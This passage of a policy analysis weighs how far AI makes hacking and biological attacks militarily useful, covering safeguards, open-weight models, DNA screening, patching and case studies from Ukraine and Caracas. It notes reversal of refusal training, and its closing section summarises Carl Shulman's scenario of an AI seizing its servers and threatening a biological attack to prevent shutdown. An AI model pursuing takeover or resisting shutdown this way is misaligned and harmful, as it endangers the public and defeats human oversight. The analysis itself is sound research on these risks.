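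It is a poorer guide to classified networks, which militaries keep separate from the internet, and to weapons, which run on unusual hardware and software. Separation makes an attack harder but not impossible, as the 2008 breach showed. Weapons are not always well protected either. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed several years of the Pentagon's own security tests. In one test, two testers got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control within a day. That was before modern AI, and the Pentagon has had years to fix what the testers found. No public test shows how current models would do against such a system.

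Outsiders know even less about how governments use AI for their own attacks. According to the California ruling, Anthropic's terms for the department's partners already permitted offensive cyber operations in January 2026. The ruling also cites news reports from April that the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, had begun to deploy Anthropic's Mythos model. Neither detail shows whether the US government has used AI to break into a foreign military's computer systems, or whether AI gave it access that its hackers could not have gained without it.

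## How far safeguards and defences reduce the danger

Even an attacker with a capable AI still has to get past safeguards and defences, which work in three ways. Safeguards on AI models and limits on who may use them deny the attacker help. Other measures block a later step, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, or control systems that nobody can reach from the internet. Patches, backups, vaccines and plans for restoring power limit the damage. (Deterrence works on the attacker's willingness instead.)

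How much AI safeguards and order checks help depends on the attacker. A novice who relies on a commercial chatbot and buys materials from ordinary suppliers may face both. A government can train its own model and run its own laboratories, so it may avoid them. Vaccines and backups work equally well against any attacker.

The effects of independent measures also multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that safeguards stop nine in ten would-be attackers and a later barrier independently stops nine in ten of the rest, so that one in a hundred gets through. If every attacker can use a model without safeguards, one in ten gets through, even though the later barrier works as well as before.

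### Safeguards and restricted access

Safeguards against hacking have improved quickly. OpenAI's figures imply that attempts to trick GPT-6 Astra succeeded about a fifth as often as attempts to trick GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence from biology is older and less encouraging, since most of the novices in Zhang and colleagues' trial reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted from models from early 2025.

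A developer that runs its own model can supplement refusals by watching for suspicious patterns of use and closing accounts, as Anthropic did with the Chinese state-linked hackers in 2025. The group had already broken into several organisations by then, so monitoring shortened the campaign but did not prevent it.

Developers can also restrict who can use a model. Anthropic first offered Claude Mythos to selected companies and the US government, so they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), supports such "trusted access" because defenders need the same abilities as attackers. A safeguard that blocked all work on software flaws would hamper defenders too.

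### Why open-weight models limit these measures

Once a model's parameters are public, its developer can no longer monitor users, filter requests or close accounts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that users can often reverse refusal training. Safeguards did little to hinder AISI's 2026 tests of two leading open models. Open models have benefits, including for safety research and for organisations that want to keep their data private, but their developers cannot correct mistakes after release.

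A developer can still decide what a model learns before release. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

| Open-weight model | Score on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws |
|---|---|
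| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot's cuts removed 9.5 points of a 57.2-point improvement, or about a sixth. The effect on attackers was smaller, because they can choose the best open model. Without the cuts, that would have been Moonshot's, at 90.5 per cent. Instead it was DeepSeek's, at 85.7 per cent, so the cuts lowered the best available score by less than five points. The benefit would be larger if every developer of open models did the same.

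Hacking may be especially hard to remove from a model because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming, which customers want. Dangerous biology is a narrower subject. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI and AISI filtered it out of the training data of some small models. The models still lacked this knowledge after a good deal of retraining, and their other abilities showed no measurable loss. Nobody has shown that filtering works as well for the largest models, but this result is more encouraging for biology than Moonshot's is for hacking.

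If open models are going to acquire dangerous abilities anyway, it matters how far they lag behind closed ones, because AISI describes that interval as time for defenders to prepare. AISI found that on short hacking tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and on simulated networks it matched one released almost seven months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* assessed the newer GLM-5.3 using a hacking index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. On general ability, Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a wider gap on tests whose questions are private.

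| Comparison | How far open models trail closed ones |
|---|---|
| AISI, hacking, open models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, hacking, open models tested in 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

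The private tests may be more reliable, because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to public questions. Every estimate of the lag is still under a year. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, so a lag of four to ten months would put an open model of similar ability between March and September 2027. AISI warns that past gaps do not predict whether open models will repeat closed models' recent jumps. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American test in which the best open model of the time was still far behind at exploiting software flaws. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since more than doubled that model's score on Moonshot's test.

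Price will not slow attackers much either. AISI estimated that a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

### Screening DNA orders

Many biologists order DNA from companies that make it to specification. Companies that screen orders compare each one with sequences from dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Screening works regardless of which AI model the customer used or whether it had safeguards. The laboratory trials with novices did not test this barrier, because the organisers supplied the materials.

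Most large gene-synthesis suppliers screen orders voluntarily. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, follow a common procedure and are usually said to hold about 80 per cent of the market. Two arguments for making screening compulsory are that it protects the public only as well as the least careful supplier does, and that careful suppliers bear a cost that others avoid.

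Governments have been slow to make screening compulsory. A 2024 American framework would have made federally funded researchers buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The administration's AI Action Plan that July again called for requiring federally funded institutions to use suppliers that screen, this time with enforcement. In early 2026 no federal law yet required every American supplier to screen, though Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had introduced a bill that would. Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory in the European Union, subject to approval by the European Parliament and member states.

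Screening software also has to keep up with AI tools that design new proteins. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers worked with screening companies to update the software, which then caught about 97 per cent of the AI-redesigned proteins most likely to be dangerous. This is a good result for a single filter, but the software will need further updates as design tools improve. Screening would also do little against a state that makes its own DNA.

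### Separating control systems from the internet

Separation protects equipment even from undiscovered flaws, because attackers cannot exploit a machine they cannot reach. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, an article on a trade news site, reports that the NCSC's first piece of advice in December was to remove internet access from anything that does not need it. The NCSC also told organisations that if they cannot scan, patch or monitor an internet-facing system, they should assume attackers may already have compromised it.

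Separation is rarely complete, since engineers and suppliers need access, and the AI models in Booz Allen's laboratory crossed into the control network within minutes. CSIS also repeats a report that Mythos proved able to breach the US government's most sensitive classified systems within "hours". Those systems should be among the best separated, but the report is second-hand, and it is hard to tell whether the model crossed the separation or began inside without knowing what access it started with. Partial separation mainly delays an attacker, which is useful only if someone is monitoring the network.

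### Can defenders find the flaws first?

The argument that AI favours defenders starts with the software maker's advantage in finding and repairing flaws. Attackers and defenders can use the same model to look for flaws, but the maker can search a program before release and has the source code and the people who wrote it. Once the maker fixes a flaw, no attacker can use it. If flaws are finite and AI finds them faster than programmers create new ones, attackers should eventually run short of flaws. Bruce Schneier expected defenders to gain more in the long run for essentially this reason.

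There is evidence for the first half of this argument. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had received more than a thousand fixes in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The second half is less certain, because AI now writes much new code and experts cited by CSIS warn that more than a tenth of it introduces new vulnerabilities.

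A patch protects a system only once someone installs it. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, although Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. Hospitals cannot easily switch off equipment that patients depend on to install a patch, and some of it runs software that its maker no longer supports. Power companies have similar trouble patching controllers that they expect to run without interruption for decades.

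AI makes this delay more dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding that an open model turned published security fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users received the update. Suppose an organisation installs updates every 90 days, so a new fix waits between 0 and 90 days. If attackers need 30 days to build an attack after the fix appears, the organisation is exposed for 20 days on average (60² ÷ 180). If AI cuts that to one day, the average exposure rises to 44 days (89² ÷ 180). An organisation that installs every fix within a day is not exposed in either case.

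This explains why officials now want much faster patching. An FBI official quoted in *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries* (Starks, 2026) said organisations could no longer patch quarterly and should do it continuously. The NCSC asks organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that AI will not simply do this work for defenders. An attacker's software can detect whether an attack succeeded, and a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm. Defenders have no such clear signal, and a bad patch can shut down the system it was meant to protect. A person therefore has to weigh each change, which slows defenders down. According to Martin, Chismon concludes that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

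Chismon's argument is strongest for hospitals and power plants, where a mistaken change could hurt people, and weaker for software companies, which can test a fix on copies before releasing it. Both sides may therefore be right about different organisations. AI could make new, well-maintained software much safer while leaving old equipment more exposed than before. CSIS expects defenders to benefit eventually if they deploy AI widely, but it predicts "severe vulnerability" until they do.

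### What good practice can stop

The best evidence that ordinary defences still work is the NCSC's finding of 24 November that good practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers' tools were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC cautioned that future tools might be stealthier. Jason Bilnoski, a senior official in the FBI's cyber division, likewise expected the measures that would have stopped past attacks to stop those of the next 18 months.

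Good practice can prevent an attack only if the target follows it. The NCSC's finding is therefore more reassuring about a well-run military network than about the thousands of small companies and utilities that a country also depends on.

A week later the NCSC was more worried, because the Astra models had taken over Zero Energy even though AISI had built it to follow many of the recommended practices. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC now thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet official security standards. The NCSC also told organisations that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date, and that open models were likely to reach comparable ability during 2027.

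The December statement concerns what the newest models could do, not what attackers had done, so it does not contradict the November one. The NCSC said that its advice was not new, that such attacks would probably be detectable, and that the test did not prove that AI could reliably defeat any hardened organisation. But a well-configured network with nobody watching it was not enough on Zero Energy, so good practice now has to include people or systems that can respond within hours, and many small organisations have neither.

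### Defensive AI for infrastructure operators

Governments and developers have started several programmes to close this gap. S&P Global (2026) describes an American executive order of 2 June that directed federal agencies to help local utilities, rural hospitals and community banks get AI-enabled security tools. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* describes one developer programme, Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

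| Programme | What it offers | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | $100 million of credits for over 150 companies and the US government to test Mythos | Began before Mythos's wider release |
| Gold Eagle (White House) | A clearinghouse that uses advanced AI to tell government and industry which flaws to fix first | Announced on 14 July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity Accelerator Program (American Public Power Association, with federal money) | Security assessments for public power utilities, including their control systems | Taking applications in July 2026 |
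| Cyber Shield (NCSC) | AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in British government networks and critical infrastructure | In development in September 2026 |

Most of these programmes help operators find flaws, but the operators still have to fix them. A small utility with one computer specialist might take a year to work through the list. A utility association official told S&P Global that fixes will have to arrive as quickly as AI finds the problems. CSIS notes that AI-enabled defence has had its best results in pilots and controlled settings, and wants Congress to fund help for local utilities.

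Coordination is another weakness. CSIS points out that private companies own most American infrastructure and mostly do not have to cooperate with the government. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency is supposed to lead the civilian response to a major attack but cannot give orders to other departments. Some centres that share threat information now charge membership fees because they have lost funding, and the fees are likely to put off the smallest operators.

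### The balance in biology, grids and networks

| | Denying help | Blocking a later step | Limiting the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Works on closed models; filtering training data may help with open ones | DNA screening, widespread but largely voluntary | Slow: a new vaccine takes months |
| Power grids | Does little against states, the most capable attackers | Separation, which varies from site to site | Fast for a local outage, slow if equipment is destroyed |
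| Computer networks | Weakest, because capable open models exist already | Access controls and monitoring, if somebody responds | Patches and backups, fast for some organisations and slow for others |

In biology, defenders have to rely on prevention. The first Covid-19 vaccine won approval 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome, and the international target for the next pandemic is 100 days. An unchecked outbreak that doubled every week would grow about 20,000-fold in 100 days (2^(100/7)). Isolation and other public health measures would slow it, but Hendrycks and colleagues are right that attackers have the advantage once a disease is spreading widely. Defenders have the advantage before that point, because an attacker needs skill, materials and secrecy, and lacking any one of them can end the project. Small improvements in screening are therefore worth more than they would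 be if society could recover quickly.

The main strength of power-grid defenders is recovery. Ukraine's engineers restored power within hours in 2015, although the control centres were not fully working again for more than two months. In POWER's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), Siemens Energy, which sells equipment and services to utilities, contrasts the 15 minutes AI may need to exploit a flaw with the months utilities take to recover. But a utility can spend months rebuilding its computers while its customers have power. Manual operation gives good protection against a short attack on a few sites. It would give less if attackers destroyed large transformers, which can take more than a year to replace, or if a utility had automated so much that its staff no longer knew how to work by hand.

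Attackers currently have the clearest advantage in computer networks, because they can already use open models and many organisations patch slowly. Defenders also have the best chance of reversing the advantage there, since a software company can send one fix to millions of machines. A military with a well-staffed security team could benefit early. The civilian suppliers of its power, water and communications probably won't, and Volt Typhoon kept access to such suppliers' networks for years.

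## When damage becomes military advantage

An attacker who gets past every safeguard and defence has done damage. That damage becomes a military advantage only if someone exploits it and the attacker is willing to face the response.

### Three ways to gain from an attack

An attack can weaken enemy forces directly, by making soldiers ill or depriving them of fuel, communications or computers. It can also briefly prevent the enemy from seeing or responding properly, which gives other forces time to move. Or an attacker can coerce a government by threatening to cause or continue damage unless it gives way.

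| Way of gaining | Timing | Reliability | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakening troops | Flexible, if the effect lasts until the fighting | Must affect enough of the force to change a battle | Must spare the attacker's own troops |
| Opening a window | Exact, often to the hour | Very high, because other forces risk their lives on it | Must hit particular systems for a known period |
| Coercing a government | Flexible, but the threat must last through the bargaining | The victim must believe the attacker can do it | The attacker must be able to stop |

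The military advantage that planners discuss most is a temporary opening for other forces. Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's head of cyber policy, told a congressional committee in April that cyber operations can "create windows of opportunity" for those forces, and called AI a force multiplier for such operations (Sutton, 2026). According to Sutton, China's pre-positioning in American infrastructure is meant to prepare for disrupting military logistics and delaying deployments. Such disruption would have to last for days or weeks.

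A commander also has to compare a cyberattack with the alternatives. Suppose a cyberattack has a 70 per cent chance of blinding a radar on schedule and a bomb has a 95 per cent chance. If they succeed or fail independently, using both gives a 98.5 per cent chance (1 − 0.3 × 0.05), so the cyberattack adds 3.5 percentage points. It would add far more if bombs could not reach the radar, and it would be an amplifier in the strict sense only in that case.

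Unless it belongs to a larger insurgency, a small group has no troops to exploit the temporary weakness an attack creates, so it usually has to rely on coercion. Terrorists have a poor record at this. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), Max Abrahms found that 28 groups had achieved 7 per cent of their 42 policy goals. None of those groups could credibly threaten an epidemic or a national blackout, so the record may understate what such a threat could achieve.

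### Why sceptics doubt that cyberattacks win battles

Thomas Rid's *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012) is the best-known sceptical work. Rid follows the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz in holding that an act of war must be at least potentially violent, serve as a means to an end, and have a political purpose. Rid knew of no cyberattack that met all three conditions and classed the known cases as sabotage, espionage or subversion. This argument is mostly about terminology. Sabotage can help an army win, so a cyberattack could be a military amplifier without being an act of war.

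In *Invisible Digital Front*, Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov compared records of more than 1,800 cyberattacks and about 26,000 acts of violence in Ukraine between 2014 and 2016, testing statistically whether changes in one were followed by changes in the other. They found that cyberattacks had little or no effect on the fighting, which suggests that the attacks did little to hamper or coerce the other side. Hackers on both sides had trouble even responding to events on the battlefield. The timing of cyberattacks in Syria's civil war was also unrelated to the fighting.

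This is good evidence that routine wartime hacking does not move front lines. It is weaker evidence about rare, carefully prepared attacks, because many of the recorded attacks were minor and an average over hundreds of them could hide the effect of one that mattered.

A second statistical study covered military and cyber campaigns between rival states from 2000 to 2010. Nadiya Kostyuk and Erik Gartzke report in *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia’s Invasion* (2022) that states seldom used cyber operations to support or replace conventional force. One reason they give is that hackers need a long time to find a usable weakness, which makes it hard to keep pace with events on the ground. The other is that cyber operations and conventional force suit different purposes. Hacking is good for stealing secrets and swaying opinion, but seizing a neighbour's land requires troops.

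Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 largely fitted this pattern. In December of that year, Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment concluded that Russian cyberattacks may have helped modestly in the initial invasion but had done negligible damage since. Ordinary radio jamming gave Russian troops an edge in the battle for Kyiv. The attack on satellite modems an hour before the invasion may have added to that edge, though nobody has confirmed this.

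Lennart Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), offers an explanation for these disappointing results. Hackers work by secretly exploiting systems that somebody else designed and can repair. They have to find a weakness, use it without being noticed, gain access, and keep that access until they can produce the effect they want. Maschmeyer argues that this limits three things:

- **Speed** is the time from the start of an operation until it has an effect.
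- **Intensity** is how badly the attack affects each target, and how many targets it affects.
- **Control** is how far the attacker commands the target system and the consequences of interfering with it.

Maschmeyer thinks an attacker can maximise at most two of speed, intensity and control, because improving one tends to worsen the others. Careful control takes time, and a hurried team does less reconnaissance, so it makes more mistakes and is more likely to be caught. A team that wants a bigger effect has to enter more systems, and any of the victims may discover the intrusion.

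Past attacks show the trade-off. The hackers who cut off power in Ukraine in 2015 had good control, but they spent at least six months inside the power companies' networks to cause an outage of a few hours. NotPetya was extremely destructive, but its makers could not keep it out of Russia. In January 2022, hackers defaced 70 Ukrainian websites, but most were soon restored.

Maschmeyer tested the theory on five disruptive Russian operations against Ukraine, using interviews, leaked documents and technical reports. Russia was a leading cyber power with years to practise on a weaker neighbour, so the limits should have been easier to escape there than almost anywhere. But we can't conclude from five operations by one country that every attacker faces equally tight limits. Jason Healey (2022) thought the theory ignored several key factors. After this critique, Maschmeyer (2022) argued that cyber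 operations become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. If he is right, such operations are least useful in the situations the military claim is about.

### The Ukrainian outage of October 2022

The clearest known case of a cyberattack cutting power during a war happened on 10 October 2022, the day Russia began several days of missile strikes on Ukraine's infrastructure. Mandiant investigated the attack, and in *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology*, Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023) attribute it to Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence that had entered the victim's network by June.

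The timing suggests coordination but does not prove it. Sandworm may have had the attack ready up to three weeks earlier, so it could have been waiting for a particular moment. If it had picked a day at random from those three weeks, the chance of picking the day the strikes began would have been about 5 per cent. But Russia presented the strikes as retaliation for an explosion on the Crimean bridge two days before, and the hackers could have been reacting to the same event without any joint plan. Louise Marie Hurel's commentary for RUSI describes the cyber attack and the strikes as coordinated. Proska and colleagues, who had examined the victim's systems, said they lacked the evidence to judge whether they were.

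The cyberattack's effect is even harder to establish. Mandiant did not disclose where the outage was, how long it lasted or how many people it affected. The Record's *Ukraine energy facility took unique Sandworm hit on day of missile strikes* (2023) reports that Nathan Brubaker, Mandiant's head of emerging threats, said the company could not separate the hackers' contribution from that of the missiles and the emergency shutdowns that followed.

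No public account describes Russian troops taking advantage of the outage. Mandiant's chief analyst, John Hultquist, saw little sign of a practical military purpose and thought the aim was probably to add to the psychological strain on civilians. That would make it an attempt at coercion, which Russia was already pursuing with missiles on a far larger scale. The Record notes that power cuts in that period often left millions of Ukrainians without water and heating. Ukraine did not give in that winter, which is a reason to doubt that a smaller blackout caused by hackers would force a determined government to do so.

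The attack also supports Maschmeyer's trade-off, because Sandworm apparently gained speed by giving up intensity. The hackers may have needed only two months to develop the part that interfered with the grid, but Proska and colleagues observe that the attack involved fewer disruptive actions than the 2015 and 2016 attacks.

### The blackout in Caracas

The raid that captured Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026 is a better example of a window, since aircraft and soldiers were arriving as the lights went out. Parts of Caracas lost power, and somebody physically damaged at least three substations. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said publicly that Cyber Command had contributed to the operation, but whether hackers caused the blackout is still disputed.

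Defense One (2026) reports that cyber operations targeted the radar, the internet and the grid. Unnamed US officials had given the New York Times a similar account. Gary Barlet, a former US Air Force cyber officer, told Axios that the lights went off at once, without the flickering of an ordinary failure. Several affected substations had power again within two hours, which Barlet thought unlikely if bombs had hit them.

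CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* (2026) also presents evidence that the outages had a physical cause. Videos show bullet holes, wrecked equipment and oil leaks, and grid specialists who watched them said this damage alone could explain the outages. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan engineer, said that few areas lost power and that their outages lasted a couple of hours, whereas she would have expected outages from a pure cyberattack to last minutes. When the article appeared, neither the Pentagon nor Cyber Command had confirmed that hackers cut the power.

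Both accounts could be partly right. The officials said, according to SecurityWeek, that most people lost power for minutes but some areas near the military base lost it for up to 36 hours. A brief cyberattack followed by gunfire at a few substations would produce that pattern. So would several other combinations, including one that former White House official J. Michael Daniel suggested, in which spies or local accomplices operated the switches by hand.

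If hackers did cut the power, the raid shows that a cyberattack can create a military opening at a planned time, but not that one can be arranged quickly. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, estimated that the planners needed months to find the cyber targets and days to prepare the physical ones. Brigadier General Ryan Messer of the Joint Staff told senators that the groundwork was laid far in advance, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Wake of Venezuela, Nonkinetic Effects ‘at the Forefront’*. Venezuela's grid was also old and failing, and Montgomery called it an easy target.

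The United States could probably have carried out the raid without the blackout. It sent about 150 aircraft, some of which could jam radars, and Hurel thinks bombing is more certain to work than a cyberattack. But Sutton stressed that no Americans died in the operation. A president might refuse a raid likely to kill dozens of soldiers but approve one that seemed safe, so a cyberattack that made a raid seem safer could matter even if the force was strong enough without it. No public evidence shows that a cyberattack affected the decision in this way in January, or that AI had any part in the blackout.

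### Would AI remove the limits?

Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, accept most of the sceptics' account of the past but attribute the limits to human capacity. They argue that analysts can study only so many targets and operators can run only so many attacks at once, whereas an AI system could watch thousands of targets, notice when a software change closed off its access, and find another way in. Four of the five contributors work for security companies and so have a commercial interest in the threat, though their argument does not depend on private data.

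They also dispute the claim that the effects of cyberattacks are too temporary to matter. If attackers can disable systems faster than engineers restore them, a series of short outages becomes a long one. The average number of sites out of action equals the rate of successful attacks multiplied by the repair time. If repairs take six hours, or a quarter of a day, four successful attacks a day keep one site down on average, and 40 a day keep ten down. The weakness in this argument is that defenders learn from each attack. They can disconnect the equipment and operate it by hand, which would reduce the rate of successful attacks.

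Their best evidence that cyberattacks can be repeated and timed comes from operations against Iran that they attribute to Israel. Hackers disabled about 80 per cent of the country's filling stations in October 2021 and about 70 per cent in December 2023, even though Iran had two years between the attacks to improve its defences. In June 2025, four days after Israeli airstrikes began, an attack reportedly erased data at an Iranian bank, and another destroyed $90 million of cryptocurrency the next day.

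These cases count against the view that a cyber weapon works only once. They are much weaker evidence about AI, because the paper does not show that AI carried out any of the attacks, and the first came before today's language models. It also does not show that Iran changed its policy in response. The hackers seem to have relied on access built up over a long time, which is the slow preparation that Maschmeyer's theory predicts.

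Bahrami and colleagues concede that the public record contains no complete example of an AI-enabled strategic campaign. They leave open whether AI breaks Maschmeyer's trade-off or only shifts it, so that an attacker can do better on every dimension but still has to sacrifice some of one to gain more of another. Maschmeyer's wording allows for the second possibility, because he says the trade-off holds when all else is equal, and all else is not equal when the hacker becomes more capable.

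| Sceptical finding | What AI could overturn | What would probably remain |
|---|---|---|
| Rid: no cyberattack has been an act of war | Little, since speed and scale do not make an attack violent | Sabotage can still help an army |
| Kostyuk and Zhukov: no visible effect on fighting | Hackers' inability to keep up with the battlefield | Many cyberattacks hit things soldiers do not depend on |
| Kostyuk and Gartzke: states rarely combine hacking with force | The difficulty of preparing attacks in time | Hacking cannot occupy territory |
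| Maschmeyer: speed, intensity and control trade off | Much of the cost in speed | Wider attacks are easier to discover, and unfamiliar equipment may behave unexpectedly |

The strongest argument that AI could make cyber attacks more useful in war is that it could make them faster. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took over AISI's hardest simulated network in about 15 hours, although it began with a foothold and faced no defenders. Sandworm needed months in Ukraine. If that difference carried over to military targets, hackers could respond to a battle during the fighting, and Kostyuk and Zhukov's data from 2014 to 2016 would be a poor guide to future wars.

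Control over an attack's effects will be harder to improve. A commander needs to know in advance that a radar will stop working at two in the morning and stay off for an hour. Attackers can rarely rehearse on the enemy's actual equipment, and a success rate measured in a simulation cannot provide that assurance.

Some of the delay is organisational. An article in War on the Rocks argues that US Cyber Command inherited the patient habits of an intelligence agency, and so takes weeks or months over operations that could take hours. This weakens Maschmeyer's claim that the slowness is inherent in hacking. It also limits how much AI can speed up attacks, because software that can prepare an attack overnight helps little if the government takes three weeks to approve it.

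### Why armies have found biological weapons hard to use

Biological weapons do badly on the same tests. Infected soldiers can go on fighting for days before they fall ill, so an attack cannot help troops who are about to advance. Weather affects where an agent goes and how long it survives. A contagious disease can also spread to the attacker's own soldiers and civilians, or to neutral countries.

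Biological weapons can harm the army that uses them. In 1942 the Japanese army spread disease in the Chinese provinces of Zhejiang and Jiangxi, and its troops then entered the contaminated areas. By one account, more than 10,000 of them fell ill and about 1,700 died. Natural epidemics can also harm both sides. The 1918 influenza put huge numbers of soldiers out of action on both sides of the First World War, and historians still disagree about whether it helped either.

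When President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, he said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The decision did not prove that they were useless. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted to keep the option, and the United States gave up little because it already had nuclear weapons. It also had reason to discourage a weapon that poorer countries might be able to afford.

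A state without nuclear weapons might therefore judge differently, particularly if it wanted a threat rather than a battlefield tool. Iraqi officials later told United Nations inspectors that in 1991 commanders had advance permission to use biological and chemical warheads if Baghdad came under nuclear attack. A delay of several days hardly matters for that kind of retaliation. Soviet planners are likewise thought to have had in mind an all-out war in which they would strike targets far from their own troops.

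A government that openly threatens a biological attack to coerce an opponent admits to breaking the treaty that bans such weapons and gives the opponent a reason to strike first. The threat also loses value once it is carried out, especially if the disease is contagious, because the attacker cannot promise to stop the spread when the victim gives in.

Terrorists don't need precise timing because they mainly want to cause fear. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people and closed a US Senate office building for about three months. They caused far more disruption than the number of victims would suggest, but they won no concession and gave no armed force an advantage. In 1984 a religious group in Oregon made 751 people ill with salmonella in a plot to win a county election by keeping other voters at home, but it failed to take control of the county.

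An AI that helped someone make a known agent would not solve any of these problems, because it would not change the agent's incubation period or how the wind spreads it. The developers' tests described earlier measure how much AI helps with planning and making weapons, but they provide little evidence about whether an army could use those weapons. AI therefore seems more likely to increase the number of people who could cause mass death with a biological weapon than to give an army a useful one.

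### Who would be willing to attack

Fear of retaliation often restrains states more than technical difficulty does. In *The Big One*, General Paul Nakasone, the former head of Cyber Command, told Axios that if China attacked the United States, Americans would "not necessarily" respond "only in cyberspace". GovAI doubts that the strongest states would black out a large part of the American grid in peacetime, also because they would fear retaliation.

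An invented example shows why greater ability may not change such a decision. Suppose a government values its aim at 10 units and an attack has a 20 per cent chance of achieving it, for an expected gain of 2. The government would lose 100 units to retaliation, and the chance of being identified and punished is 50 per cent, for an expected loss of 50. If AI raises the chance of success to 80 per cent, the expected gain rises to 8, still far less than the expected loss. At that success rate, attacking would be worthwhile only if the chance of punishment fell below 8 per cent.

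In a war, one more attack brings less extra punishment because the two sides are already doing each other great harm. If that extra punishment is only 5 units, an attack with an expected gain of 2 is not worth making, but it becomes worth making if better AI raises the gain to 8. Better AI could therefore matter a good deal to a government at war but very little to the same government in peacetime.

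Small attacks often go unpunished, but an attack small enough to escape a serious response is usually too small to help an army. Britain, for example, has announced no retaliation for the July incident at its small generator and has not publicly blamed Iran for it.

AI could make attackers harder to identify. If spies and criminals use the same models, their code and methods may look alike, and a government could disguise its attacks as crime, although the developer of a commercial model would have records of its use. Biological attacks can be even harder to trace. The FBI's investigation of the anthrax letters, for example, took seven years.

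Anonymity is of limited use to an attacker who wants a military advantage. If a blackout is meant to let an army cross a border, the army's arrival identifies the attacker. A government that wants concessions has to identify itself to demand them. Secrecy helps most when a state wants to weaken an opponent before a war, or to do harm without gaining directly from it.

Small groups have less to lose than governments. They may have no territory, industry or population for an enemy to hit, and some of their members expect to die. Some restraints remain, since leaders want to survive and a massacre can drive away supporters. A group that governs territory or depends on a friendly state also has something others can threaten. But deterrence is much less reliable against a sect that welcomes catastrophe than against a government, so limits on such a group's ability to carry out an attack matter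 more.

AI might also make leaders more willing to attack, by making an attack look easy and safe or by reducing the number of people who have to agree to it. There is little direct evidence for either effect, and leaders may hesitate to start a war that depends on software they cannot fully test.

War could also begin without a decision to attack. The former officials interviewed for *The Big One* tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a deliberate strike. Nakasone described a scenario in which a state breaks into the systems behind another country's food or water supply, then loses control of an AI agent there, causing an outage it never ordered. The victim might well treat that as an attack and retaliate. The state responsible would have started a conflict without gaining an advantage, because its forces would not have been ready to move.

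## Whether an AI system could use these attacks to defeat armed forces

An AI system acting against people's wishes would start with no soldiers and few machines of its own. Some writers argue it could make up for this by combining attacks that take a lot of thought and little equipment. Hacking fits that description best, and a biological weapon takes far less heavy industry than a nuclear one.

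Carl Shulman, who researches the risks of advanced AI, made this argument in a June 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. In Shulman's account, an AI takes over the servers it runs on, uses stolen money to hire people, threatens a biological attack to deter governments from destroying its data centres, and offers advanced technology to countries that side with it.

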